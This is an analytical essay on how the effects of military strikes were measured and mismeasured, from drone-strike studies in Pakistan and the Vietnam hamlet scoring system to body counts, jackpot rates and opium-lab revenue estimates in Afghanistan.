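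The weather instrument is reasonable, but the base closure predicts strikes much more strongly. The closure in effect divides the data into the years before and after November 2011. The deaths that led to it could have affected militancy directly, and relations between the two countries changed in other ways at the same time. Saeed and Spagat control for some years and for major Pakistani offensives, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

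Their estimate of extra bombings also keeps growing by about 0.4 a week, from about 0.4 after one week to 1.2 to 1.3 after three and about 1.6 after four. Revenge for a particular strike should eventually die down, whereas a steady excess would appear if strikes and bombings were both simply more common before the base closed. Taken literally, the four-week estimate implies more suicide bombings than Pakistan suffered. In their working paper, Mahmood and Jetter found no increase in suicide attacks within two months of a strike, and they suggest that such attacks may take longer to prepare.

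Some retaliation certainly happened. In March 2009 gunmen attacked a police academy in Lahore, far from Waziristan, and killed 18 people. Baitullah Mehsud, then the TTP's leader, said the attack was revenge for drone strikes. Saeed and Spagat also quote a Pakistani whose neighbor drove a car bomb into an army convoy after a strike killed his mother, two sisters and young brother. Such accounts establish a motive, though a group already at war with the Pakistani state might have attacked the academy anyway and cited the strikes afterward as justification.

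Opinion surveys do not settle how common the motive was. In a survey by Aqil Shah, 71% of respondents from North Waziristan said strikes did not create militants, and only 8% said they did. Saeed and Spagat object that he mostly interviewed elders, lawyers, officials and students, who had reason to fear the Taliban. They add that a few dozen volunteers could carry out many bombings in response to the strikes even if most of their neighbors approved of them.

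Violence might also spread without any new recruits. In *The drawbacks of drones*, Gartzke and Walsh (2022) argue that strikes drive militants into cities, where they face unfamiliar ground and a stronger government presence, so they turn to civilians as easier targets. Gartzke and Walsh found that strikes that killed militants increased attacks on civilians in urban areas and did not reduce attacks on the government. Civilian deaths in the strikes had no detectable effect on terrorism, which fits displacement better than revenge. This result also agrees with Mir's finding that civilian deaths brought the groups no surge of recruits, although Mir considers the campaign a success.

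Johnston and Sarbahi also checked whether strikes displaced militant attacks. They widened the area around each struck district in steps of 25 kilometers, up to 150, and found no significant increase in attacks at any distance and a decrease within 25 kilometers. This is good evidence that militants did not just move nearby, but it does not cover cities farther away, and a move to a city could take longer than the single week they examined.

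### Days, borders and factions

Jaeger and Siddique (2011), in *Are Drone Strikes Effective in Afghanistan and Pakistan?*, show that the estimated effect of a strike can depend heavily on how many days later it is measured. They used daily data from 2007 to 2010 to estimate how strikes affected Taliban attacks on each of the next 21 days, adjusting for earlier attacks in both countries. In Pakistan, an attack was 8.2 percentage points more likely five days after a strike and 8.9 points less likely after thirteen days. They interpret this as revenge in the first week, followed by deterrence or lost capacity in the second. When they measured the number of attacks instead of whether any took place, they found a decrease in both weeks.

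A model that estimates 21 separate daily effects will usually produce one or two that stand out by chance. Jaeger and Siddique therefore tested all the days together and still found that strikes affected violence in Pakistan. But the effect was no longer significant when they grouped the data by week or month. If strikes had caused a large and lasting change in either direction, the effect should have remained significant. Strikes had no clear effect on suicide attacks in Pakistan or Afghanistan.

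The pattern was reversed for Afghanistan. The daily data showed no overall effect, while the monthly data showed fewer Taliban attacks after strikes. That could be the most important result for the United States, which had troops there, but it rests on only 48 months of data, and attacks there also varied with the seasons. Results for particular factions were inconsistent. In the parts of Afghanistan where the Haqqani network fought, attacks fell two days after a strike in North Waziristan and rose nine days after.

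Jaeger and Siddique also separated strikes that killed a militant leader from those that did not. In Pakistan, an attack was 17.8 percentage points less likely three days after a leader's death, and 13 percentage points less likely twelve days after a strike that killed no leader. Because these reductions were similar, they concluded that strikes worked by deterring militants and that the loss of a leader mattered little. But only 34 of 205 strikes from 2008 to 2010 killed a leader, and many of the others were probably aimed at ordinary fighters and hit them. The strikes they call "unsuccessful" are therefore not misses in Rigterink's sense, and a decrease in attacks afterward could reflect the deaths of those fighters as well as fear.

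### A local fall and a national rise

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things.

| Study | Area | Time window | Outcome | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Tribal areas and up to 150 km around | Same week, 2007–2011 | Attacks on civilians | Week in which a strike happened | Fewer |
| Mir and Moore | Area covered by the program | Months, compared with the year before | Insurgent attacks and casualties | The program as a whole | Fewer |
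| Jaeger and Siddique | Pakistan and Afghanistan | 1 to 21 days, 2007–2010 | Taliban attacks | Day on which a strike happened | Mixed in Pakistan, no daily effect in Afghanistan |
| Mahmood and Jetter | All of Pakistan | Up to 60 days, 2006–2016 | All terrorist attacks | Wind | More, but not within single years |
| Saeed and Spagat | All of Pakistan | 1 to 4 weeks, 2008–2016 | Suicide bombings | Cloud, rain and a base closure | More |

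A local decrease and a national increase in attacks can both be real. Suppose that the program cut attacks in its area from 21 a month to 10, in line with Mir and Moore's estimate, and that strikes caused 16% of attacks in the whole country, as Mahmood and Jetter first calculated. Pakistan averaged about 87 attacks a month, so strikes would have caused about 14 of them. For both to be true, the rest of the country must have had about 25 more attacks a month than it would have had without the strikes.

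This explanation is arithmetically possible, but Mahmood and Jetter's own results do not support it. They found that strikes increased attacks both inside and outside the tribal areas. This contradicts the local decrease found by Johnston and Sarbahi and by Mir and Moore, and the difference in areas cannot explain the conflict. Given how the wind instrument performs within single years, the local decrease is the more credible finding. Geography better reconciles that decrease with Gartzke and Walsh's findings on urban attacks and Saeed and Spagat's on distant bombings.

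It remains unclear whether there was an increase elsewhere, or how large it was. The two national estimates rely mostly on slow changes over several years, when many other things were changing too. The cause of any increase would matter as much as its size. If militants had only moved, ending the strikes might have brought them back to Waziristan without making the country any safer, but if the strikes were creating new militants, ending them would have reduced the total.

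### What a commander would have seen

By Mir and Moore's figures, monthly attacks in the area under the drones fell from about 21 to between 8 and 12, and casualties fell even faster. A commander who saw only these figures would reasonably have concluded that the campaign was working and asked for more drones. The figures would have been accurate, and the strikes may well have caused the improvement, but a bombing 200 kilometers away would not have been counted.

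National figures might not have corrected this impression. In the US government database that Jaeger and Siddique used, Taliban attacks in Pakistan rose from 95 in 2007 to 290 in 2009, then fell to 158 in 2010, the year with the most strikes. Mahmood and Jetter used the Global Terrorism Database, which covers all groups and shows attacks rising until early 2013, when they reached almost seven a day. Staff could have presented either series in good faith. The second series includes sectarian and separatist violence that had little to do with drones, and its compilers changed how they collected data from 2012 onward, which may account for part of the later rise.

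Whether the commander was wrong also depends on the campaign's aim. Mir writes that the United States used drones mainly to prevent attacks on its own territory, and he thinks they damaged al-Qaeda enough to disrupt such plots. By that standard, more bombings in Pakistani cities would be a terrible side effect but not a failure, though a Pakistani minister responsible for those cities would judge the campaign differently.

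The strikes' effect on later violence is hard to determine. In June 2014 Pakistan's army began a large ground offensive in North Waziristan. Saeed and Spagat found that suicide bombings dropped sharply during the offensive, and by then there were few drone strikes. Mir argues that the strikes had weakened the militant groups and that the army consolidated the gains, since drones cannot hold territory. But the drop is also consistent with the view that violence fell because the strikes had nearly stopped.

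The improvement did not last. Several TTP factions that had broken away rejoined the group in 2020, and its attacks increased after the Afghan Taliban took power in Kabul in August 2021. By 2024 militant violence in Pakistan was the worst in nearly a decade. This revival casts doubt on Mir's judgment that Pakistan was a capable enough partner to make the gains last. It does not show that the strikes failed to reduce violence in 2010, because it began after the drone campaign had ended and was helped greatly by the TTP's refuge in Afghanistan.

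## The Vietnam hamlet score that helped direct bombing

Researchers studying the drone campaign in Pakistan had to look for chance events, such as wind and cloud, that changed when strikes happened. The Vietnam War provides a better natural experiment. From 1970, American planners received computer-generated grades of how secure South Vietnam's hamlets were, and the grades influenced which hamlets came under fire. Because the computer rounded its results, two nearly identical hamlets could get different grades.

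The United States was defending South Vietnam's government against the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency that North Vietnam supported. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) describe the American aim as a stable noncommunist state that could survive without massive American help. American forces dropped about 500 pounds of ordnance for every resident of South Vietnam. Advocates of bombing expected it to weaken the insurgents, deter villagers from helping them and convince the population that the government would win.

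### From letter grades to a Bayesian score

The Hamlet Evaluation System began in January 1967 at the request of US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara. According to the US National Archives' guide to the data, *Hamlet Evaluation System Files* (2023), American advisers graded each hamlet in their district from 1 to 5 on 18 indicators, half of them about security and half about development. The total determined the hamlet's letter grade, from A (81 points or more) to E (26 or fewer). Analyses of the results went to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the secretary of defense and the president.

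The army soon commissioned *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), which compared advisers' ratings with those of villagers, hamlet chiefs and the study's own analysts. The researchers judged the system reasonably reliable for following security trends, but thought some indicators were questionable as evidence about a single hamlet. They found no sign that advisers inflated their ratings. They had tested only whether observers agreed with one another, and they noted that nobody had an independent standard of pacification for checking whether the observers were right.

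NARA adds that the advisers had graded by different standards. The Defense Department therefore introduced a new version in July 1969, in which advisers supplied facts and a computer did the grading. Advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and some quarterly. The computer sorted most of the answers into 19 topics and calculated a score for each topic.

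For every topic, it began by assuming that the hamlet was equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). It then applied Bayes's rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence:

new probability of a class = old probability × chance of the answer in that class ÷ overall chance of the answer

Suppose that a question asks whether insurgents entered the hamlet last month, and the adviser answers no. With invented chances, the calculation looks like this:

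| Class | Points | Probability before | Chance of a "no" in this class | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20% | 90% | 36% |
| B | 4 | 20% | 70% | 28% |
| C | 3 | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| D | 2 | 20% | 30% | 12% |
| E | 1 | 20% | 10% | 4% |

Weighting the points by the new probabilities gives a score of 3.8. The next answer would change the probabilities again, and the topic's final score could fall between 1 and 5.

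The chances used in the arithmetic were less objective than the arithmetic itself. For at least one topic, officials surveyed field officers, whose estimates varied widely, then threw out the most extreme estimates and averaged the rest. The new system had replaced each adviser's opinion of his own hamlets with other officers' pooled opinions of what an answer meant, which made the grades consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

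### Two hamlets and a rounding line

The computer rounded each topic score to a whole number, then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until the hamlet had one grade. To combine two scores, it averaged them and rounded down. Dell and Querubin give the example of a hamlet with topic scores of 4.7 and 4.49. These become 5 and 4, and the hamlet gets a 4, or B. A hamlet with 4.7 and 4.5 gets two 5s and an A. Rounding could even give the higher grade to the hamlet with the lower average. One with scores of 4.9 and 4.4 would get a B, while one with 4.6 and 4.6 would get an A.

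In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, Dell and Querubin explain that the computer never saved or printed the unrounded scores, so air force planners saw only whole numbers. The planners also considered the goals for the military region, the enemy's movements and the positions of friendly troops. But over half of air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence, and corps commanders planned most strikes in advance under a quota. As the air war grew, planners stopped answering the detailed questions once required before they assigned an aircraft, and a one-digit hamlet score was easy to use under those conditions.

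The air force history that lists hamlet security among the planners' considerations dates from 1969, before the new grades were issued. The best evidence that planners used those grades is therefore statistical. Dell and Querubin found the probability tables among uncataloged papers at a US army base and the advisers' answers on old computer tapes. They used both to recalculate the unrounded scores and measure how far each hamlet had been from the nearest rounding threshold.

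Their method, regression discontinuity, compares cases just above and just below an arbitrary cutoff, on the assumption that everything except the treatment changes smoothly there. A hamlet at 4.49 should be about as secure, rich and remote as one at 4.5. If the first comes under more fire and its security then worsens, the extra fire is the likely cause. As in the wind studies, dividing the jump in the outcome by the jump in fire gives the size of the effect. The rounding created this comparison by accident, but an armed force could set one up deliberately.

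In the quarter after a grade came out, hamlets just below a line came under air or artillery fire in 5.4 percentage points more months than hamlets just above one. The average was 28% of months. The difference varied from one line to another:

| Line | Share of hamlets in the study | Months with fire, just above | Months with fire, just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 35% | about 5% | about 10% |
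| B to C | 46% | about 25% | about 30% |
| C to D | 16% | about 50% | about 50% |
| D to E | 3% | about 55% | about 75% |

Four-fifths of the hamlets were near the top two lines, so the results mostly concern places the government held fairly well and provide little evidence about Viet Cong strongholds.

### Checking the comparison

The most convincing check uses the pilot phase in the second half of 1969, when the computer produced grades but nobody distributed them. If hamlets just below a grade cutoff later drew more fire for some reason other than their grade, they should have drawn more during the pilot too. Dell and Querubin found no such difference. Their estimate for the pilot was slightly negative, and its margin of error excludes a gap as large as the later one.

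They also found that hamlets on either side of the cutoffs between grades were mostly similar before the grades came out in fire, insurgent activity, schooling and several dozen other characteristics. Advisers could hardly have moved a hamlet across a cutoff on purpose, since they knew neither the unrounded score nor the probabilities used to calculate it. The grades did not affect where American or South Vietnamese ground troops operated in the next quarter, or where development teams worked.

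One of these comparisons is less reassuring. Over the whole period before grading, the share of months in which a hamlet came under fire was 2 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a line than for those just above it. That gap could be chance, but it is nearly half the size of the gap after grading.

A bigger problem is that the study's main measure of bombing combines air strikes with artillery. It comes from advisers' reports of "air or artillery fire" near populated areas. Dell and Querubin attribute the extra fire mainly to aircraft because the grades did not change ground operations, but artillery can fire at a new target without any troops moving. The air force's incomplete records also suggest that more ordnance fell near hamlets below the lines, but the estimate is too noisy to be conclusive. The evidence that the grade led to more fire on hamlets is good, but how much of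 that fire came from aircraft is uncertain.

*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) uses pilots' reports of air attacks within two kilometers of a hamlet to study about 10,000 hamlets in late 1969. Among hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74% of those bombed in September were still fully under its control in December, compared with 51% of those not bombed that month. Because commanders may have bombed the places where the Viet Cong was strongest, Kocher and colleagues used control in July and August as an instrument for bombing in September. Dell and Querubin object that past control probably affects later control directly, which would invalidate the instrument. Their objection is persuasive even though Kocher and colleagues adjusted for control in September. The findings of Kocher and colleagues agree with Dell and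 Querubin's, and their study measures bombing better, but its causal evidence is weaker.

### Effects on the insurgency and the state

Dell and Querubin report their results as the change from no fire to the average amount, which was fire in 26% of the months until the American withdrawal. The ranges below are 95% margins of error calculated from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Sample average | Change, in percentage points | Range |
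|---|---|---|---|
| Active Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
| Active Viet Cong political organization | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
| Households active in civic organizations | 29% | −13 | −27 to 0 |

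The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Over the rest of the American war, the share of months in which hamlets came under fire was only 4.4 percentage points higher just below a score cutoff than just above it, and the villages of hamlets just below were about 4.5 points more likely to have a guerrilla squad. The figure of 27 points extends this difference about sixfold, assuming the effect grows linearly. That assumption cannot hold across the full range, since it implies that a hamlet under fire every month would be 103 points more likely to have a squad than one that was never hit.

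Displacement does not seem to explain the result. Guerrilla squads consisted of local villagers, so more squads meant more local fighters, not just units arriving from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin also found little effect in villages within ten kilometers of the bombed hamlets, and the effects they did find there were mostly in the same direction as in the bombed hamlets.

Many of the outcomes come from the same questionnaires as the grades, and an adviser who knew a hamlet had come under fire might have described it differently. Other sources partly reduce this concern. Military records show more American operations and attacks near the more heavily hit hamlets in later years. In separate opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets below the lines reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated their officials less effective at providing security.

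The outcomes in the last three rows of the table are closer to the political aim than any in the studies of Pakistan. To survive without American troops, South Vietnam needed villages that paid taxes, ran schools and took part in organizations outside the insurgency. Bombing made all three less likely. It had no clear effect on health care, youth organizations or public works, and it did not produce the large movement to the cities that some American strategists had wanted. South Vietnam fell in 1975 to an invasion by North Vietnam's regular army, so weak village government cannot by itself explain the defeat.

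In Chechnya, by contrast, Jason Lyall found that rebel attacks fell in villages after Russian artillery shelled them more or less at random. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the Chechen rebels were more local, and so more exposed to pressure from their neighbors, than the Viet Cong, which had a national organization behind it. They also note that Lyall counted attacks, whereas their own study measured control. Insurgents who fully control a village have little need to attack anyone there, so few attacks can mean that either side controls it.

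### How the score fed back into the bombing

The computer recalculated the grades every quarter from answers that described each hamlet after any recent fire. According to Dell and Querubin, an average amount of fire made a hamlet 19 percentage points less likely to be in their high-security group in the next quarter. Lower security reduced the hamlet's next score, which raised the chance of more fire.

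This could make two similar hamlets diverge, as an invented example shows. Suppose hamlets graded 4 come under fire in 20% of months, those graded 3 in 40%, and those graded 2 in 60%. A hamlet's score rises by 0.4 per quarter if nobody fires on it, and each 10% of months with fire reduces that change by 0.2.

| Quarter | Hamlet X: score and grade | Months with fire | Hamlet Y: score and grade | Months with fire |
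|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.51, grade 4 | 20% | 3.49, grade 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 3.51, grade 4 | 20% | 3.09, grade 3 | 40% |
| 3 | 3.51, grade 4 | 20% | 2.69, grade 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 3.51, grade 4 | 20% | 2.29, grade 2 | 60% |

After three rounds, the gap has grown from 0.02 to 1.22. An officer who looked up hamlet Y in the fourth quarter would see that its security had deteriorated and that it then came under heavier fire. He could reasonably conclude that the planners had responded to a growing threat. Every score would have been accurate when the computer produced it, so an audit of the scores would not reveal the problem.

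The rule would have worked well if bombing had improved security. A low grade would have brought more bombing, which would have raised the grade and so reduced the bombing. But if bombing harmed security, the same rule would have pushed the grade lower and brought still more bombing. A planner therefore could not judge the rule without knowing how bombing affected security, and the score did not measure that effect.

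The real loop was weaker than the invented one. The difference in fire across the lines was 5.4 points in the first quarter and averaged 4.4 over the rest of the war, so it persisted but did not grow. It may have persisted partly because planners kept returning to familiar targets out of habit. The quotas probably also limited the damage, because more strikes on one hamlet left fewer for others. Fire became less common overall as the Americans withdrew. The loop had more effect on which hamlets were hit than on the total amount of fire.

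### Marines and army

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between two military regions. The marines commanded the northern region until March 1970. They placed small units in villages, worked with local militias and supported schools and clinics. The army commanded the region to the south and relied more on large raids and heavy firepower.

Within 25 kilometers of the boundary, hamlets on the marines' side were 56 percentage points less likely to have an armed Viet Cong presence and 48 points less likely to suffer an attack. They also had better access to education and health care. But the Viet Cong's political organization was equally active on both sides, and local administration and civic life did not differ significantly.

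This comparison is much weaker than the one based on rounding. It involves only one boundary and 302 hamlets in 64 villages. The boundary followed an older provincial border, and the marines' side already had more roads and perhaps more colonial military posts. The two services also differed in other ways, such as how they rotated officers. Only 13 of the hamlets in the opinion surveys were close enough to the boundary for this comparison, so Dell and Querubin widened the area to 100 kilometers. They found that people in the marines' region viewed Americans more favorably. Viet Cong attacks had been similar on both sides before the marines arrived, which supports the comparison. Even so, it can show only that the marines' overall approach may have worked better than the army's, not which part of that approach mattered or whether either was better than staying out.

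### What carries over to other strikes

These results don't show how large the effects of drone strikes on individuals would be. Half the bombs from an F-105, a common American bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target. Napalm and cluster bombs spread the damage further. Kocher and colleagues argue that such violence fails to deter because villagers cannot protect themselves by staying out of the insurgency. Strikes that reliably kill only participants might deter others, who could stay safe by not joining. But this requires identifying participants correctly, and it is doubtful that analysts did so in Pakistan when they chose targets by their pattern of behavior.

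The rounding comparison also covers only hamlets that came under fire because their grade was slightly lower. Planners with good intelligence about a Viet Cong headquarters would have bombed it whatever the grade, and such strikes may have been more useful. Dell and Querubin consider their results most relevant when a force expands its air campaign faster than its intelligence. The lesson applies to any force that can strike more targets than it can investigate, not to all bombing.

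The score had merits as a description. Large changes in it corresponded to changes in security on the ground. Kocher and colleagues point out that nobody can observe control directly when insurgents hide, so combining many answers was a sensible way to reduce error. Exaggeration that affected all hamlets equally would not distort comparisons between them. Trends over time are less certain because the Defense Department gave political factors more weight in January 1971, so a grade could change even if the hamlet had not.

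A grade could correctly show where the government was weak without showing where a bomb would help. In terms of the earlier noisy target list, the grade measured enemy strength in a hamlet, not V, the value of striking it. Pool and colleagues had suggested in 1968 that advisers could use the hamlet reports to choose priority areas for military operations. Their study tested whether observers agreed about a hamlet's condition, but not whether operations in the worst-rated hamlets would improve it.

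## What commanders counted in Vietnam and Afghanistan

While computers graded hamlets, American commanders in Vietnam also counted the enemy dead. The body count suited a strategy of attrition, which aimed for a "crossover point" where the enemy would lose fighters faster than he could recruit them. But it covered only one side of that comparison:

change in enemy strength = recruits − losses

Killing can also affect recruitment. Suppose that an insurgent group gains 300 recruits a month regardless of its losses, plus one angry relative or neighbor for every two fighters killed. The extra recruits raise the crossover point from 300 deaths a month to 600. If every death brought in at least one recruit, no number of deaths would be enough. Dell and Querubin found that guerrilla squads were more common in hamlets under heavier fire, which suggests that some such link existed in Vietnam but doesn't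 show how strong it was.

False reports make the error worse. If 30% of 600 reported dead were not fighters, the group lost 420 men and gained 510, so it grew by 90 in a month when its enemy believed it had stopped growing. In *Military Pressure and Body Counts in Afghanistan* (2019), Jonathan Schroden, a CNA analyst who spent 13 years studying the war, warns against rewarding units for enemy dead. He expects such rewards to bring back the inflated reporting, indiscriminate killing and misleading assessments seen in Vietnam.

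US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld revived the crossover question in a 2003 memorandum, asking whether the United States was capturing, killing or deterring more terrorists each day than religious schools were recruiting. Jonathan Smith quotes the memorandum in *We Own the Night* (2012).

### Seven thousand missions

American special operations forces in Afghanistan worked in a cycle known as "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze, disseminate". They identified a person, located him, and killed or captured him, then used the phones and papers they found to choose the next target. In *What Have We Learned from the 9/11 Wars?* (2026), Schroden describes how General Stanley McChrystal's counterterrorism task force went from several raids and strikes a week to ten or more a night. McChrystal later commanded the whole war in Afghanistan, followed by General David Petraeus, and raids became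 more frequent under both.

Special operations teams in Afghanistan carried out about 7,100 counterterrorism missions between May 30 and December 2, 2010, or 38 a day, according to totals the NATO-led coalition gave The Long War Journal. They killed or captured more than 600 insurgent leaders, killed more than 2,000 other fighters and captured over 4,100. Jonathan Smith compares the growth in night raids with other indicators, which measure different steps in the chain of outcomes.

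| Step in the chain | Indicator | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes made | Night raids per month | From 100–125 in mid-2008 to as many as 1,000 in mid-2010 |
| Targets hit | Leaders killed or captured | About 1,500 in the year to early 2011, a fivefold increase in two years |
| The group's own attacks | Insurgent attacks | Up every year from 2008 to 2010; the latest 2011 figure was below 2010's |
| Political aim, in part | Afghans who thought the country was on the right track | From 38% in 2008 to 47% in 2010 |
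| Political aim, in part | Afghans who feared for their safety | From 48% in 2008 to 54% in 2010 |

The rise in attacks does not prove that the raids failed, because commanders sent raiding teams where the insurgency was strongest. The United States also greatly increased its troops in those years, which gave insurgents more people to attack. Jonathan Smith calls his conclusion tentative and says that national totals may hide local effects. Still, the first two indicators improved greatly while the third got worse.

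In 2009 a coalition spokesman put the insurgency at 20,000 to 30,000 full-time fighters. The estimate was the same at the end of 2010, although attacks had risen by more than 54%. Some critics suspected a political motive, since a higher estimate would have undermined the case for more raids. It is also very difficult to count people who fight part-time and hide among civilians.

The force removed only about one leader for every twelve missions. Yet published estimates of the "jackpot" rate, the share of raids or strikes that got their intended target, ranged from 50% to 95%. The jackpot rate could be much higher because it counted targets of any rank. If half of the 7,100 missions got their target, only about one in six of those targets was a leader. The rate measured how well the force found the people it looked for, but not whether they were worth pursuing.

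A leaked coalition list from September 2010 named 744 people to kill or capture and ranked them from one to four by importance. According to The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, 44 of them were in Kunar, a province on the Pakistani border. Only one of the 44 had the top rank, and more than 80% had the third. Once a force has removed the most valuable targets, it can keep up its count only by targeting lower-ranked people.

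In *We Owned the Night, We Lost the War* (2026), a review of Schroden's book on these operations, Benjamin Van Horrick writes that each strike gave a result that staff "measured, briefed, and then rewarded". Most other data were so poor that the number of missions became the only reliable metric, and headquarters relied on it regardless of its connection to the aim. Schroden adds that the military consistently promoted people who practiced and advocated this approach. He quotes a Navy SEAL who had learned from McChrystal that "if you can't get quality, get quantity of missions".

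This testimony comes from people who know the institution well, but a comparison of the careers of officers with high and low raid counts would be better evidence. The number of special operations strike teams grew along with the counts, from four in 2009 to twenty in 2011. The military may have rewarded high counts with larger budgets, or it may only have decided to escalate.

### Jackpots and the unidentified dead

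The Intercept's documents show how the military calculated success in Operation Haymaker, a campaign to hunt members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Kunar and neighboring Nuristan in 2012 and early 2013. During the campaign's busiest five months, forces carried out equal numbers of ground raids and air strikes.

| | Ground raids | Air strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
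| Success rate on the military's slide | 48% | 70% |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| People killed per jackpot | 0.2 | 8.2 |

The success rate is the number of jackpots divided by the number of missions. By that measure air strikes were clearly better, because it did not count the other people they killed. The raids also captured 61 people, and interrogators could question them and release any who turned out to be innocent. A commander might still have preferred air strikes because they put fewer of his own soldiers at risk, but the success rate left out that advantage too.

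Over 14 months, air strikes killed 219 people and produced at least 35 jackpots. The slides labeled the dead "EKIA", for "enemy killed in action". The intelligence official who leaked them told The Intercept that the military applied this label to any man of fighting age unless evidence proved he was not a combatant. Only this anonymous official described the rule, but the slides show that the label covered many people who were not the intended targets.

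Many of these people may well have been fighters, since Taliban commanders often travel with armed men. But if half of the roughly 184 who were not jackpots were civilians, the label would wrongly add 92 people to the enemy dead and remove them from the civilian toll, making both figures look better. The force that fired the missile also decided who counted as an enemy, much as officials in Pakistan could classify a dead man as a leader.

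The task force that ran special operations across Afghanistan reported 14 incidents with civilian casualties in more than 2,000 missions between September 2011 and September 2012. A leaker who had read reports written after such missions said the true number was much higher. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times as likely to kill civilians as strikes by conventional aircraft. His research covered a particular period and can't be used to correct the task force's figure, but it casts doubt on the assumption that drones were more precise.

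The paperwork for one strike shows how narrowly success could be defined. In October 2012, officers requested permission to kill Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander. Under "desired results", their form read "Kill Qari Munib". Elsewhere on the form, they predicted that his death would reduce attacks on coalition and Afghan forces, and that a backlash among local people was unlikely. After the strike, the results line on the summary recorded one enemy killed, with confirmation that he was Munib still pending, but did not mention attacks.

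Yet Haymaker's staff also tried to measure effectiveness. They rated both the loss of important al-Qaeda members and the disruption of the group's safe haven as "marginal". They noted that air strikes killed about one al-Qaeda target a year, which allowed the group to recover easily. The command therefore had evidence that its count was a poor guide, but another slide in the same set still predicted that eliminating targets in one district would "provide demonstrable measures of success".

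### Revenue denied to the Taliban

In November 2017 American forces began to bomb buildings where Afghans processed opium into morphine and heroin. By August 2018 they and the Afghan air force had destroyed as many as 200 of these "labs", and American officials said the strikes had denied the Taliban $46 million. The dollar figure, unlike a count of destroyed buildings, appeared to measure an effect on the enemy.

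Mansfield (2019), in *Denying Revenue or Wasting Money?*, explains how they arrived at such figures:

revenue denied to the Taliban = number of barrels × $205,000 × 20%

The $205,000 was the revenue traffickers supposedly expected from each barrel, and the 20% was the Taliban's supposed share. Both numbers were fixed, so the result could change only with the number of barrels, which made it a measure of performance expressed in dollars.

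Mansfield tested the formula against the military's own strike videos, satellite images and interviews with people who ran the labs. One lab in Helmand province had 120 barrels, so the formula put the Taliban's loss at $4.9 million. According to the interviews, the Taliban charged a fee per kilogram, usually about 1% of the product's value, and so lost about $2,100 plus some irregular payments. Lab owners had reason to understate what they paid the Taliban, but even if they had hidden nine-tenths of it, the official estimate would have been over 200 times too high.

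Part of the error came from the 20%, which included a tax that the Taliban had already collected from farmers at harvest. A larger part came from the assumption that a destroyed lab stayed out of business. New barrels cost $16 to $28 each, and operators could replace a lab in three or four days. In January 2019, all 29 of the bombed sites that Mansfield's team had identified were still in ruins, and satellite photographs would have shown the damage, but most of the labs in two of the three areas he studied had moved.

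Few of the labs seem to have been active when the bombs fell. On the first night, destroying nine buildings in the town of Musa Qala cost at least $1.25 million and did at most $120,000 worth of damage. Three of the nine were not labs. Across the campaign, strikes typically cost ten times the value of the damage they did. This ratio matters less than how easily operators reopened, because a costly strike can be worthwhile if it deprives an enemy of something he can't replace.

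An American general said intelligence showed that the strikes were throwing the Taliban "off their game". The strikes may have had some such effect, and Mansfield did not interview the Taliban. But people interviewed near the labs described fear and anger toward the government and foreign forces. They also blamed the bombing for a collapse in opium prices that had several other causes, including a record harvest.

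### District control and military pressure

In 2017 the American commander in Afghanistan, General John Nicholson, called control of the population the "most telling" metric in a counterinsurgency. The government then controlled about two-thirds of the population, and he wanted to raise that to 80% within about two years. According to Schroden, the government had been losing ground to the Taliban since November 2015. By spring 2019 the coalition had stopped assessing which side controlled each district, saying the assessments were "of limited decision-making value" to the commander.

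Critics accused the Pentagon of hiding bad news. Schroden's explanation was that the command had changed its theory of how to succeed. Nicholson's successor, General Austin Miller, wanted to put enough military pressure on the Taliban to get them to negotiate, so he cared less about who held a given district. American aircraft carried out more strikes in 2018 than in the previous three years combined, and joint commando raids more than doubled over the following winter.

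Schroden inferred that the new measure was the number of Taliban killed. The US military had stopped publicizing such numbers in 2009, but he found signs that it still used them. Weekly updates to the acting secretary of defense highlighted rising Taliban deaths, and a figure of 1,900 terrorists killed or captured was cited at a ceremony for a returning Ranger battalion.

He sees some sense in this measure, since a command that expected pressure to produce a settlement needed to know how much pressure it was applying. But he classifies the dead as an output and a peace deal as the outcome. He therefore recommended tracking the Taliban's negotiating positions and concessions, along with civilian casualties. Civilian harm from air strikes and search operations was higher in the first three months of 2019 than in any first quarter since the United Nations began keeping systematic records.

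Schroden's explanation and the critics' suspicion could both be true. A command may sincerely adopt a new theory because the old measure shows that the previous one is failing. Whatever the motive, nobody could any longer use the coalition's own data to check whether the government was losing districts faster as strikes increased. A command that changes its strategy can keep collecting the old measure, at least long enough to compare it with the new one.

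The United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in February 2020, and Miller's supporters can say that pressure led to it. But the United States also wanted to leave, and the Taliban may have signed mainly because the agreement provided for American troops to withdraw.

### What the killings achieved

The most detailed defense of targeted killing in Afghanistan, Wilner's *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan* (2010), concerns how well the Taliban fought. Wilner studied four Taliban leaders whom coalition forces killed between May 2007 and February 2008. He compared attacks in equal periods of two or three weeks before and after each death.

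| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Small-arms and rocket attacks | 180 | 207 |
| Improvised bombs | 109 | 116 |
| Improvised bombs that failed | 19% | 34% |
| Suicide bombings | 43 | 29 |
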